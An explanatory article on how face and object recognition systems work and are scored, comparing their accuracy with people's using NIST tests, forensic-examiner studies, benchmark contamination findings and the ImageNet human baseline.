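# Face and object recognition: above human accuracy in controlled tests, less reliable in real use

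## How machines recognise faces and objects, and how they are scored

Face recognition automatically matches people's faces in photographs and video. Object recognition automatically names what an image shows, such as a dog, a teapot or a school bus. Both now rely on deep neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled pictures. People use face recognition to unlock phones, airlines use it to board passengers, and police forces use it to search their photograph files. Object recognition and related methods help to read X-rays and steer vehicles. On good photographs, the best systems match or beat people at both tasks. They make more mistakes, or stranger ones, when the picture is poor or unusual, when somebody tries to deceive them, or when a search covers millions of people. They also handle some groups of people less well than others.

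The earliest face recognition systems, in the 1960s, needed a person to mark the landmarks on each face by hand, as Kim, Jain and Liu recount in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025). Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic system in 1973. For decades afterwards, engineers chose what the systems measured, first distances between landmarks and later patterns of light and dark. In the 2010s, neural networks that learn their own measurements replaced these methods. DeepFace, an early example, was trained on 4 million photographs of about 4,000 people. The largest public training set now in common use holds 42 million photographs of 2 million people.

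### Naming an object

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. An image classifier feeds those numbers through a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable settings called weights. During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct label for each picture and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times across the whole collection.

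The network's final layer produces one score for each class on a fixed list. A formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. It raises the constant e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. Scores of 4 for "dog", 2 for "wolf" and 1 for "fox" become roughly 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The classifier outputs the class with the highest share, in this case "dog".

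Those percentages only rank the labels on the list against each other. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, can give an image only the labels in that collection. It cannot answer "looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one". A picture of something missing from the list still receives a label, sometimes with a high percentage.

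Researchers score classifiers by top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose labelled class is the model's first guess, or by top-5 accuracy, the share whose labelled class is among its first five. If the first guess is right for 850 of 1,000 photographs and the right label is among the first five for 970, top-1 accuracy is 85 per cent and top-5 accuracy is 97 per cent. Top-5 accuracy is useful because many pictures have more than one defensible label. Firestone gives the example of Michelangelo's *David*, which one person might call "man" and another "marble". But comparing a machine's top-5 accuracy with the accuracy of a person who gives a single answer favours the machine, because it gets five guesses per image.

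### Turning a face into numbers

A fixed list of classes does not suit face recognition. A border gate has to check travellers whose photographs were not in the training set, and retraining the network for each new passport would be impractical. A face recogniser therefore outputs a description of each face that software can compare with other descriptions.

Most face recognition systems follow much the same steps. A detector finds the face in the picture. A second program locates a few landmarks on it, and the software rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth always fall in about the same places. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used five landmarks and a crop of only 112 by 112 pixels, a size many later systems adopted. A neural network then turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in *ArcFace*) arranged so that similar images get similar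 lists. The system stores the embedding and may discard the photograph.

To compare two faces, the software first scales each embedding to length one, which makes it a point on a sphere in 512 dimensions. It then multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products to get the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The system declares a match if the similarity reaches a chosen threshold.

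Somebody has to choose that threshold, and Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, describes it as the way the system's owner carries out a policy. Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software from developers around the world. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) states that similarity scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance that two photographs show the same person. Developers also use different scales, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000. A threshold that works for one product is therefore no guide to the right threshold for another, and it may stop working when the developer releases a new version.

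The embedding is also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues note that it blends every visible cue, including scars, expression and age, into one set of numbers. An operator who sees a similarity score of 0.8 for two faces usually cannot tell why they received it.

### How training pushes people apart

Embeddings are useful because photographs of one person land close together and photographs of different people land far apart. Most leading systems achieve this with margin-based training. During training, the network has one class per person, and each class has its own list of 512 numbers, which serves as a centre for that person's photographs. The score for a class is the cosine of the angle between the photograph's embedding and that centre. Deng and colleagues add a fixed penalty, the margin, to the angle between a photograph and its correct centre before taking the cosine. Suppose a photograph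 lies 40° from its own centre and 60° from the nearest wrong one. Without a margin, the network already classifies the photograph correctly with near certainty, so it learns almost nothing more from it. With Deng and colleagues' margin of 0.5 radians, about 29°, the photograph is scored as if it lay 69° from its own centre. The wrong person now scores higher, so the next adjustment of the weights moves the embedding towards its own centre and away from the wrong one. Repeated over millions of photographs, this brings each person's pictures close together and separates them from other people's.

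In symbols, training tries to minimise, averaged over all photographs,

−log { exp(s·cos(θ + m)) / [exp(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σ exp(s·cos θⱼ)] }

where θ is the angle to the correct centre, the θⱼ are the angles to all the other centres, m is the margin, and s is a scaling constant that Deng and colleagues set to 64. With m at zero this is ordinary softmax training on angles. In the 40° and 60° example, counting just those two people, the correct person's share falls from over 99.99 per cent to about 0.02 per cent once the margin comes in. The typical angle between a photograph and its own centre shrank from about 90° at the start of Deng and colleagues' training to about 30° at the end.

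After training, the developer discards the centres and keeps the part of the network that produces embeddings. Developers hope that a network trained to separate tens of thousands of identities will also separate people who were not in the training set. Only testing can show how well this works for people unlike those it was trained on.

### Two kinds of error

Verification, also written 1:1, means checking whether two images show the same person, as when a gate compares a traveller with a passport photograph. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of image pairs showing different people that the system declares a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of pairs showing the same person that it declares a non-match.

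To measure the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR), a tester runs many same-person and different-person comparisons and plots how often each score occurs. The plot has two humps, with different-person scores mostly low and same-person scores mostly high. In practice the humps' tails overlap, so no threshold avoids all errors. FMR is the share of the different-person hump's area at or above the threshold, and FNMR is the share of the same-person hump's area below it. NIST asks for different-person pairs of similar age, sex and ethnicity, since a young woman and an old man are too easy to tell apart.

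Here are twenty invented scores, ten of each kind:

| Comparison | Similarity scores |
|---|---|
| Same person | 0.82, 0.74, 0.69, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52, 0.47, 0.41, 0.33, 0.24 |
| Different people | 0.44, 0.36, 0.29, 0.22, 0.17, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.01, −0.04 |

And this is what happens to them as the threshold rises:

| Threshold | False matches | FMR | False non-matches | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
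| 0.20 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.30 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.40 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

The software is the same in every row. A bank worried about fraud would choose the bottom row and put up with annoyed customers, while a phone maker might accept a lower threshold. One error rate is of little use without the other, because anyone can reduce either to zero by changing the threshold.

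Testers therefore choose a target FMR, find the threshold that produces it, and report the FNMR at that threshold. The targets are often very low, and one false match in a million comparisons is a common one. With 10 million comparisons between different people, the threshold for that target is the tenth-highest score, so the reported FNMR can depend on a few pairs of strangers who happen to look alike.

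Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, found that many published figures are too good because some people in the test also appear in the training data. Training makes a network especially good at separating the people it was trained on. If they appear in the test, the highest scores between different people are artificially low. The threshold is set from those scores, so it is also too low, and fewer genuine matches fail. Dai and colleagues tested a network on a public collection in which they flagged 88.6 per cent of the people as also present in the training data, then removed those people from the test without changing the network. The false non-match rate rose 3.6-fold at a target false match rate of one in 10,000 and 13.9-fold at one in a million. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect.

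That overlap was extreme. Dai and colleagues put it closer to 10 per cent in IJB-C, a standard public test with 3,531 people. IJB-C has a second weakness, which is that many of its comparisons involve the same faces. At a target false match rate of one in a million, they amount to only about 2.7 million independent comparisons, so a tester would expect fewer than three independent false matches, when a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten. Both problems affect NIST's results less, because its test sets are very large and it keeps the photographs from developers.

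### Searching a gallery

Identification (1:N) compares one image, the probe, with a stored set of N images, the gallery. A watchlist is a gallery of wanted people. Identification is harder than verification because the software must give a low score to every wrong face in the gallery, and each added face is another chance for a mistake.

The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for a person in the gallery that return that person. The miss rate is one minus the TPIR. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for a person who is not in the gallery that return someone anyway. If 960 of 1,000 searches for people in the gallery return the right person, TPIR is 96 per cent. If 20 of 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery return someone, FPIR is 2 per cent. FPIR is a share of searches, while FMR is a share of single comparisons, so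 the two can differ greatly for the same software at the same threshold.

The meaning of a TPIR also depends on how the result is used. In an investigation, a detective typically receives a fixed number of candidates, say eight, ranked by score with no threshold applied. The search counts as a success if the right person is on the list, which almost always happens with decent photographs when that person is in the gallery. When the person is not in the gallery, the list still has eight names, all of them wrong, so FPIR is 100 per cent by design. Only the human reviewer, using whatever else is known about the case, can rule those eight people out. Grother therefore treats the algorithm and the reviewer as one system with a joint false alarm rate.

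An automatic system, such as an aircraft boarding gate or a camera that alerts security guards, instead applies a high threshold and acts on any match that scores above it. NIST calls this "lights out" operation. False alarms are then rare per search, but the right person must score above the threshold as well as rank first. NIST (2019) reported that for at least 5 per cent of images the right person often ranked first with a score too weak to separate from false matches. Those searches would count as hits if scored by rank alone, but a boarding gate would turn the passengers away. NIST publishes separate results for the two uses, and a quoted accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which use it describes.

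### Better than which people?

Whether a machine is "superhuman" at recognising faces depends on which people it is compared with, how long they have and which photographs are used. The people might be students, passport officers, trained forensic examiners or "super-recognisers", who have an unusual natural gift for faces. They might have a second or an hour, and the photographs might be passport portraits or frames from a shop camera. In a narrow sense, machines could be said to beat people long before deep learning. Kim and colleagues cite work from 2007 in which algorithms outperformed the average person at matching pairs of faces, particularly the easier pairs. Systems of that period still performed poorly when lighting or pose changed.

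According to Grother, machines are now far better than people at comparing photographs of strangers, especially when the people are untrained, tired, rushed or looking at faces from a group they seldom see. Machines are also better at searching large galleries, since a person can remember perhaps 5,000 faces. People may still do better with faces they know well, with twins and siblings, and at ruling out a match because of a small feature that only one photograph shows. Most tests of people use strangers' faces, which is appropriate for border checks but can mislead readers who take "better than people" to include recognising a friend.

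Researchers scrutinise human performance less than machine performance in these comparisons. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that critics often judge machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, address the lack of scrutiny with a framework for measuring people as carefully as algorithms.

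Firestone uses a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology to explain what makes a comparison between people and machines fair. Competence is what a creature knows, and performance is what it manages to do in a particular test. Babies drop their toys because their hands are clumsy, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which shows they know it should fall. An airport choosing between a machine and an officer needs to compare their performance, so it is fair to test the machine against a tired officer at the end of a shift. The claim that a machine recognises things as people do is about competence, and Firestone proposes three conditions for a fair test.

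- **Give the machine human limits.** Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool neural networks, but required the alterations to work even after the image had passed through a model of the human retina. To make a cat register as a dog, the alteration now had to add doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also said "dog". Some of the apparent gulf between people and machines had come from the eye.
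- **Give people the machine's limits.** Networks confidently label certain patterns of visual noise as familiar objects. Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns and made them choose from the network's own labels. They agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each side, even if the materials then differ.** People recognise an object from a small cropped patch until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks had seemed to decline gradually, but on patches that experimenters had selected using human results. When Funke and colleagues selected patches using the network's results, its accuracy collapsed in the same way.

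Firestone does not ask every experiment to meet all three, but a difference is more convincing if it remains when they are met. In 2020, Firestone gave the example of judging whether two simple shapes are the same. J. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) had trained nine networks on such problems, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was still at chance after a million. Eyesight could not explain the failure, and neither could a restricted list of labels, since people and networks chose between the same two answers.

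## Faces in good photographs: machines compared with people

An airport or police force choosing between software and staff needs to know how often each makes mistakes on the same photographs. NIST has tested the software for many years on millions of photographs. People have been tested in far smaller studies, and the best-known direct comparison used only 20 pairs of faces.

### How NIST tests the software

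NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023, is free and open to developers from any country. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), testing is continuous, and a developer may submit one algorithm to each of the main tracks every four months. *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a commentary by Neurotechnology, one of the participating companies, reports 451 developers in the verification track alone for October 2026. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported first entries from Iris ID and a Vietnamese telecoms company, and little change in the leading group, which includes Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics.

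NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) describes how the agency runs submitted software on its own computers. NIST measures each algorithm's output without examining how the algorithm works. It has long kept the test photographs hidden from developers. In the earlier *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Face Identification Algorithms*, Grother and Ngan tested searches on large secret collections of mugshots, webcam pictures and visa photographs. A developer must do well at verification before NIST will test its software on searches. NIST does not certify products or endorse those that score well.

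Two of the collections consist of good photographs. The mugshots show more than a million adults from the United States, facing the camera in controlled conditions. Their eyes are typically about 105 pixels apart. The visa photographs show more than 100,000 people of all ages from over 100 countries. They are smaller, at 252 by 300 pixels, and some are photographs of paper prints, but the pose is generally excellent. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the conditions in which face recognition should work. The head can turn up to 5° to either side, tip up to 5° up or down, and tilt up to 8° sideways. There are also limits on lighting, blur, expression and anything covering the face.

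NIST reports the false non-match rate for mugshots at a target of one false match in 100,000 comparisons between people of the same sex. The target for visa photographs is one false match in a million.

### Error rates on mugshots and visa photographs

The verification figures below are Neurotechnology's readings of NIST's tables. For searches, Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* gives the best miss rate of March 2023. That rate agrees with the 99.88 per cent success rate that Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported for the French company Idemia. The newer search figure is for NEC of Japan and comes from Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*.

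| Test | False matches allowed | Best error rate, early 2023 | Newest best error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot against mugshot | 1 in 100,000 comparisons | 0.21% | 0.20% (October 2026) |
| Visa photograph against visa photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 comparisons | 0.06% | no longer listed |
| Visa photograph against border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 comparisons | 0.16% | 0.14% (October 2026) |
| Search of 12 million mugshots | 3 in 1,000 searches (2023) | 0.12% | 0.07% (2025) |

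The best algorithm fails to match one genuine pair of mugshots in 500. If NEC's result refers to the same limit on false alarms as the 2023 result, its software missed the right person in seven of every 10,000 searches for someone who was in the gallery. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had taken first place in the same 12-million search, but it gave no error rate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* sums up NIST's results as about one error in 1,000, depending on conditions, which is a fair rounding for photographs of this quality.

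These results come from the best algorithms, which most buyers will not be using. In October 2026 the median developer's algorithm failed on 0.44 per cent of mugshot pairs, about twice the best rate. When one of the two photographs came from a border crossing, the median failure rate was 0.78 per cent, more than five times the best, so the choice of supplier matters less when both pictures are good.

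Accuracy improved quickly and then more slowly. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) used 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, and the most accurate algorithms that year missed fewer than 0.2 per cent of the people they searched for. By 2019 the best miss rate was approaching 0.1 per cent. In both years, a search counted as a success if the right person ranked first, however weak the score. The 2023 miss rate of 0.12 per cent is a better result than it looks, because the right person also had to score above a threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare.

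Grother illustrates the change with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm that NEC submitted in 2014 gave them a similarity score that one in 500 pairs of strangers would reach. A 2014 algorithm from Cogent gave a score that nearly half of all pairs of strangers would reach, so it had found almost no resemblance. Algorithms from Idemia in 2024 and Paravision in 2025 gave scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. An agency that still runs software from 2014 gets none of this improvement, and Grother names old algorithms as a risk in their own right.

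On plain mugshot verification, however, the best error rate fell only from 0.21 to 0.20 per cent between March 2023 and October 2026. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the test. NIST (2021) removed unsuitable pictures from its search test, including profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. Every algorithm's miss rate fell, although none of the software had changed. Filing errors also distort the results. If a clerk has filed one person under two names, a correct match between the two records is counted as a false match, and if two people share a record, correctly telling them apart is counted as a miss. With error rates at one or two in 1,000, a few such records per thousand would be enough to hide further progress.

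Other errors are real, and in 2019 NIST put most of them down to ageing over many years, facial injury and poor image quality. Grother's list from June 2026 is nearly the same, with children added. Grother nonetheless said that a search "will succeed 100% of the time" if the algorithm is recent and among the leaders, the person is in the gallery, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is within the capture envelope. Even then Grother made exceptions, including twins. About 0.7 per cent of people in the United States have an identical twin. For software that compares overall appearance, a perfect photograph does not make identical twins easier to tell apart. Apple puts the chance of a random stranger unlocking someone's phone with Face ID at about one in a million, but warns that the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children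 under 13.

### How people do on difficult pairs

NIST's continuing evaluation tests only software, so nobody knows how people would do on its mugshots. The main direct comparison is still *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Super-recognizers, and Machines* (Phillips and colleagues, 2018). Grother relied on it in June 2026 when summarizing how people compare with algorithms.

Phillips and colleagues picked 20 pairs of frontal photographs that were hard for both people and software, and gave them to 184 people. Twelve pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people. Each participant rated every pair on a seven-point scale from +3 (strong support that the photographs showed the same person) to −3 (strong support that they showed different people). The forensic examiners could use their usual tools and had up to three months.

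The researchers scored people and algorithms by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly picked same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly picked different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUC needs no threshold, so it works equally well for a person's ratings and an algorithm's similarity scores.

| Who or what | Number of people | Median AUC |
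|---|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Forensic face reviewers, who make quicker comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | – | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | – | 0.76 |
| First algorithm from 2017 | – | 0.85 |
| Second algorithm from 2017 | – | 0.96 |

In two years the algorithms went from the level of a typical student to slightly above that of a typical forensic examiner. Grother presents these results under the heading "Algorithms >> humans", which is too strong for the 2018 data. The best algorithm beat 73 of the 100 face specialists (the examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers) but lost to the other 27, including about a third of the examiners. Accuracy varied widely within each group, and four of the five groups included somebody with a perfect score. An agency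 would therefore gain a lot by picking its most accurate people, whatever their job title. Grother notes that the differences between the three specialist groups were not statistically significant.

The test was also very small. Its 12 same-person pairs and 8 different-person pairs allow only 96 comparisons between one pair of each kind, and the AUC is the share of those comparisons in which the same-person pair was rated more likely to show the same person. The best algorithm's AUC of 0.96 means that it got about four comparisons wrong, while the median examiner got about seven wrong. A difference of three comparisons, on pairs the researchers selected for difficulty, is weak evidence of how far apart the two would be on ordinary passport photographs.

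For a forensic laboratory, the most useful result came from combining an algorithm with an examiner. Phillips and colleagues put the best algorithm's scores on the same scale as an examiner's ratings and averaged them. The median AUC rose to 1.0, higher than when they averaged two examiners' ratings. Averaging helps when the algorithm and the examiner make mistakes on different pairs, because a confident correct answer from one can outweigh a hesitant wrong answer from the other. Two examiners with the same training are more likely to misjudge the same pair. The combination could still fail, since the test had only 20 pairs, and the gain may be smaller now that the software is much better.

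Most people who check faces for a living do it quickly, rather than over three months. For *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues had Australian passport officers compare a photograph with a person standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students in a second task, and no better than the general public in a standard face-matching test. Some officers were very accurate, but neither training nor years in the job explained the difference.

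That 14 per cent is not directly comparable with NIST's false match rates, because the officers looked at live faces, whereas the software NIST tests compares photographs, and NIST pairs millions of strangers without seeking out lookalikes. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The officers wrongly accepted about one impostor in seven, while the software in NIST's mugshot test wrongly accepts one stranger in 100,000 and turns away one genuine person in 500.

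NIST's strictest setting allows one false match per million pairs of strangers, a rate too low to measure in a person. Someone who judged 100 pairs every day would need 27 years to judge a million, and at that rate would be expected to make one mistake in that time. People tire long before that, so a human error rate this low is also implausible.

Current software is clearly better than students, members of the public and working passport officers at comparing good photographs of strangers. It is very probably better than most forensic examiners too, since the best algorithm of 2017 already matched them and the software has improved greatly since. The evidence for the comparison with examiners is indirect, because it combines a human test from 2018 with machine tests from 2026 that used different photographs.

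### When the same people appear in training and in the test

Many claims about face recognition rest on public test sets rather than NIST's secret ones. Dai and colleagues found that the false non-match rate (FNMR) rose steeply once they removed people who also appeared in the training data, which is good reason to distrust public test scores at strict thresholds.

Dai and colleagues first had to find which people in the test photographs were also in the training data. The network they tested was trained on WebFace42M, the public collection of 2 million people, and the test photographs came from MS1MV3, another web collection. They couldn't match people by name, so they used a second network, trained on a third collection, to search for each test person among the 2 million. Such a search always finds somebody fairly similar, so they measured how similar a chance lookalike could be by running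 the same search for 4,000 people from WebFace42M, each time hiding the person's own entry. Only one in 1,000 of these searches found a match scoring above 0.52, so they flagged any test person whose best match scored higher than that.

They flagged most of MS1MV3, unsurprisingly, since both collections grew out of lists of celebrities' names. Dai and colleagues then compared the network's scores for pairs of strangers from its training data with its scores for pairs it had not trained on. The median was almost exactly zero in both groups, and the scores differed only among the pairs who looked most alike. One pair in a million scored above 0.31 among people from the training data, compared with 0.53 among the others.

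The threshold for a false match rate of one in a million was 0.34 with the flagged people in the test and 0.53 without them. A photograph taken in bad light might score 0.45 against another picture of the same person, which would count as a match at 0.34 but not at 0.53.

The lower threshold is only part of the explanation, however. Dai and colleagues also took the people who remained after the removal and scored them at the old threshold, which separates the two causes:

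| Target false match rate | FNMR with everyone in the test | FNMR of remaining people at the old threshold | FNMR of remaining people at their own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.53% | 1.65% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 2.40% | 4.49% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38% | 4.72% | 19.14% |

In each row, the error rate rises a little over threefold from the first column of error rates to the second, because the network is worse at placing two photographs of the same person close together when it did not train on that person. The threshold causes the rise from the second column to the third. This rise is negligible at one in 10,000 and fourfold at one in a million, where it accounts for about half of the total rise.

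When Dai and colleagues removed people at random instead, 20 times over, the error rate at one in a million stayed between 1.24 and 1.87 per cent. But the people missing from WebFace42M may be less famous, with fewer good pictures on the web and more mislabelled ones, in which case some of the extra errors would occur with any network. The threshold at one in a million also depends on the highest-scoring pairs of strangers, about 51 of them. Dai and colleagues had removed pairs that scored above 0.70, assuming each was one person under two names, but a few such duplicates with poorer photographs could have scored lower and stayed in. The 13.9-fold rise at one in a million therefore indicates how large the problem can be, but its exact size is less certain than the finding that it grows as the threshold rises.

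Earlier researchers had found the same kind of overlap and thought it minor. Dai and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues, who found in 2024 that nearly half of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular older test, were also in a common training set. The overlap changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. But that test measures only the share of pairs a system gets right, which depends on ordinary pairs of strangers and hardly at all on the rare lookalikes that determine a threshold of one in a million.

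The overlap can also distort the ranking of two systems. When the test included everyone, Dai and colleagues' own network had an error rate 3.2 times lower than that of a widely used public network trained on a smaller part of the WebFace collection. Removing the flagged people cut the advantage to 1.5 times. More than half of the apparent lead came from training on more of the people in the test.

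### How many comparisons a test really contains

Even without any overlap, a test can be too small to support the error rates that researchers report from it. IJB-C, for example, is too small to reliably measure a false match rate of one in a million. Its 15.6 million comparisons between different people involve only 3,531 people. If two of them look alike and the test has ten pictures of each, comparing every picture of one with every picture of the other gives 100 comparisons. Many of these may be false matches, but they all result from the same chance resemblance.

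Researchers had disagreed about how to count. Treating every comparison as independent gives 15.6 million. Counting each pair of people once gives 3,531 × 3,530 ÷ 2, or about 6.2 million. The most cautious convention allows only as many comparisons as there are people, 3,531. Dai and colleagues measured the answer instead. They drew 1,000 random resamples of the people in IJB-C, worked out the false match rate for each, and looked at how much it varied. If p is the true false match rate, N independent comparisons would give a variance of p(1 − p)/N, so the observed variance can be turned into an effective number of comparisons:

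effective N = p(1 − p) / variance of the measured false match rate

At a false match rate of one in a million, this gives the equivalent of 2.7 million independent comparisons (95 per cent interval 1.8 to 3.9 million), so the 15 false matches observed counted as about three independent ones. The usual rule of thumb requires ten, which would still leave an uncertainty of roughly 62 per cent in either direction, and a stricter rule in biometrics requires 30. IJB-C satisfies both rules at a false match rate of one in 10,000, only the looser one at one in 100,000, and neither at one in a million, although papers routinely report results from it at that level.

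### Whether the criticism applies to NIST

NIST's collections are easily large enough. The visa collection covers more than 100,000 people, which gives about 5 billion different pairs of strangers, and the mugshots give about 500 billion. At one false match in a million, 5 billion pairs would produce around 5,000 false matches. Even if lookalikes made the effective number a hundred times smaller, the test would still meet the stricter rule.

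Overlap is harder to rule out. NIST keeps its photographs secret, but Dai and colleagues describe an overlap in the people photographed, and a developer can train on holiday pictures of someone whose mugshot is in NIST's collection. The companies in NIST's tables also train on private collections that outsiders cannot inspect. Dai and colleagues did not test NIST's data, but they found that overlap depends on where the photographs come from. In two collections of masked faces made from celebrity pictures on the web, they flagged 60 and 49 per cent of the people. In three collections for which researchers had photographed people themselves, they flagged between 0 and 0.3 per cent. Most visa applicants and people under arrest are not celebrities, so their overlap with web collections should be low. It could be higher for a company that has trained on police or passport files.

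There is also a direct reason to think that NIST's low error rates are real. The team that compiled WebFace42M submitted a network to NIST, and at a false match rate of one in a million it failed on 0.34 per cent of visa comparisons. Dai and colleagues' network, trained on the same collection, failed on 19 per cent of comparisons at that rate once they had removed the overlap from MS1MV3. If networks made that many errors simply because the faces were new to them, the visa result would have been far worse.

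The photographs are the more likely explanation for most of that difference. Dai and colleagues built another test of 150,000 people from the web, none of whom they could find in the training data of the network they were scoring. With four random pictures of each person, the network failed to match 18.5 per cent of genuine pairs at one false match in a million. With the first four pictures in each person's file, which tend to be more alike, it failed to match 0.85 per cent. For the same network and the same people, the choice of pictures changed the error rate 22-fold, more than removing the overlap had.

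## Objects in standard test photographs: machines compared with people

The choice of pictures matters as much for objects as for faces. The best-known claim that machines name objects better than people is based on one person's score on 1,500 photographs from a single collection, ImageNet. Networks passed that score in 2015. In 2020, researchers who trained more people and scored the answers more carefully found that people were still ahead on everyday objects. Other researchers have since found so many wrong labels in ImageNet that small differences between the best models mean little.

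### How researchers built ImageNet

ImageNet's builders started from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from "animal" down to "whippet". For each group, they gathered candidate pictures from Flickr and image search engines. Search engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so they also searched for variants such as "whippet dog" and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. By August 2014 they had 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 groups (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

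The scores people quote come from a smaller set, which the builders made for a yearly contest with 1,000 classes. In 2010 they picked classes at random and removed the obscure ones. In 2011 they replaced 321 classes, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", because contestants now also had to mark where the object was. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test fine distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to about 120. The classes have stayed the same since. The set has about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images with secret labels. Most published scores today are for the validation images.

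To check the labels, the builders paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw candidate pictures with the definition of one class, and picked out those that contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture, and the builders required more votes for a subtle class such as "Burmese cat" than for "cat". Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 test images and found five wrong labels, which suggested that 99.7 per cent were right. But the workers had only been asked whether a picture matched one suggested label, not which of the 1,000 classes fitted it best.

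### Where the 5.1 per cent comes from

The "human error rate" on ImageNet is the top-5 error of a single annotator. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the 1,000 class names, with 13 example pictures for each class, and let the annotator choose five classes. The first annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute and missed 5.1 per cent. GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 contest, missed 6.8 per cent of the same images. A second annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 and missed 12.0 per cent, about twice GoogLeNet's rate on those images. In nearly half of those misses, the annotator had overlooked the right class name in the list.

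In early 2015 a network from Microsoft Research reached a top-5 error of 4.94 per cent, and one from Google reached 4.8 per cent soon afterwards. Claims of superhuman accuracy date from these results. The annotator's error of 5.1 per cent was measured on 1,500 images, so it has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, far more than the networks' lead. That figure is also a poor guide to what people in general can do, as the second annotator's result shows.

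The person and the network each had five guesses, so the comparison was fair in that respect. Even so, it rewarded knowledge of the class list as much as good eyesight. Russakovsky and colleagues sorted the mistakes on the 1,500 images by cause:

| Main cause of the mistake | First annotator | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 37% | 7% |
| Did not think of the class | 24% | – |
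| Too few example pictures | 5% | – |
| Several objects in the picture | 16% | 24% |
| Small or thin object | 0% | 21% |
| Colour filter on the photograph | 0% | 13% |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other likeness | 0% | 6% |

The first three rows account for about two-thirds of the annotator's mistakes, and all three reflect a lack of knowledge. The network had trained on at least 732 pictures of every class, while the annotator could consult only 13 per class. A person who recognizes a dog but cannot name its breed gets no credit. GoogLeNet could identify the breeds but missed things that no annotator would, such as an ant on a stem or the sunglasses on a standing person.

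### Five trained people against the networks of 2020

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) gave people much better preparation and changed the scoring. One photograph of a wedding party is officially labelled "picket fence", for the fence in the background, so "gown" would be wrong under top-1 scoring. Top-5 scoring is too lenient. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a network can list all five and be right without telling them apart.

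Three of the researchers therefore reviewed the 182,597 different answers that 72 networks had given on about 40,000 images, and marked each one right or wrong. A picture of a desk could now have "screen" as a second right answer, and an elephant with tusks could be an "African elephant" or a "tusker". About 18 per cent of the ImageNet pictures had more than one right answer. Under this multi-label scoring, a person or network gives one answer, which is marked right if it matches any of the right answers.

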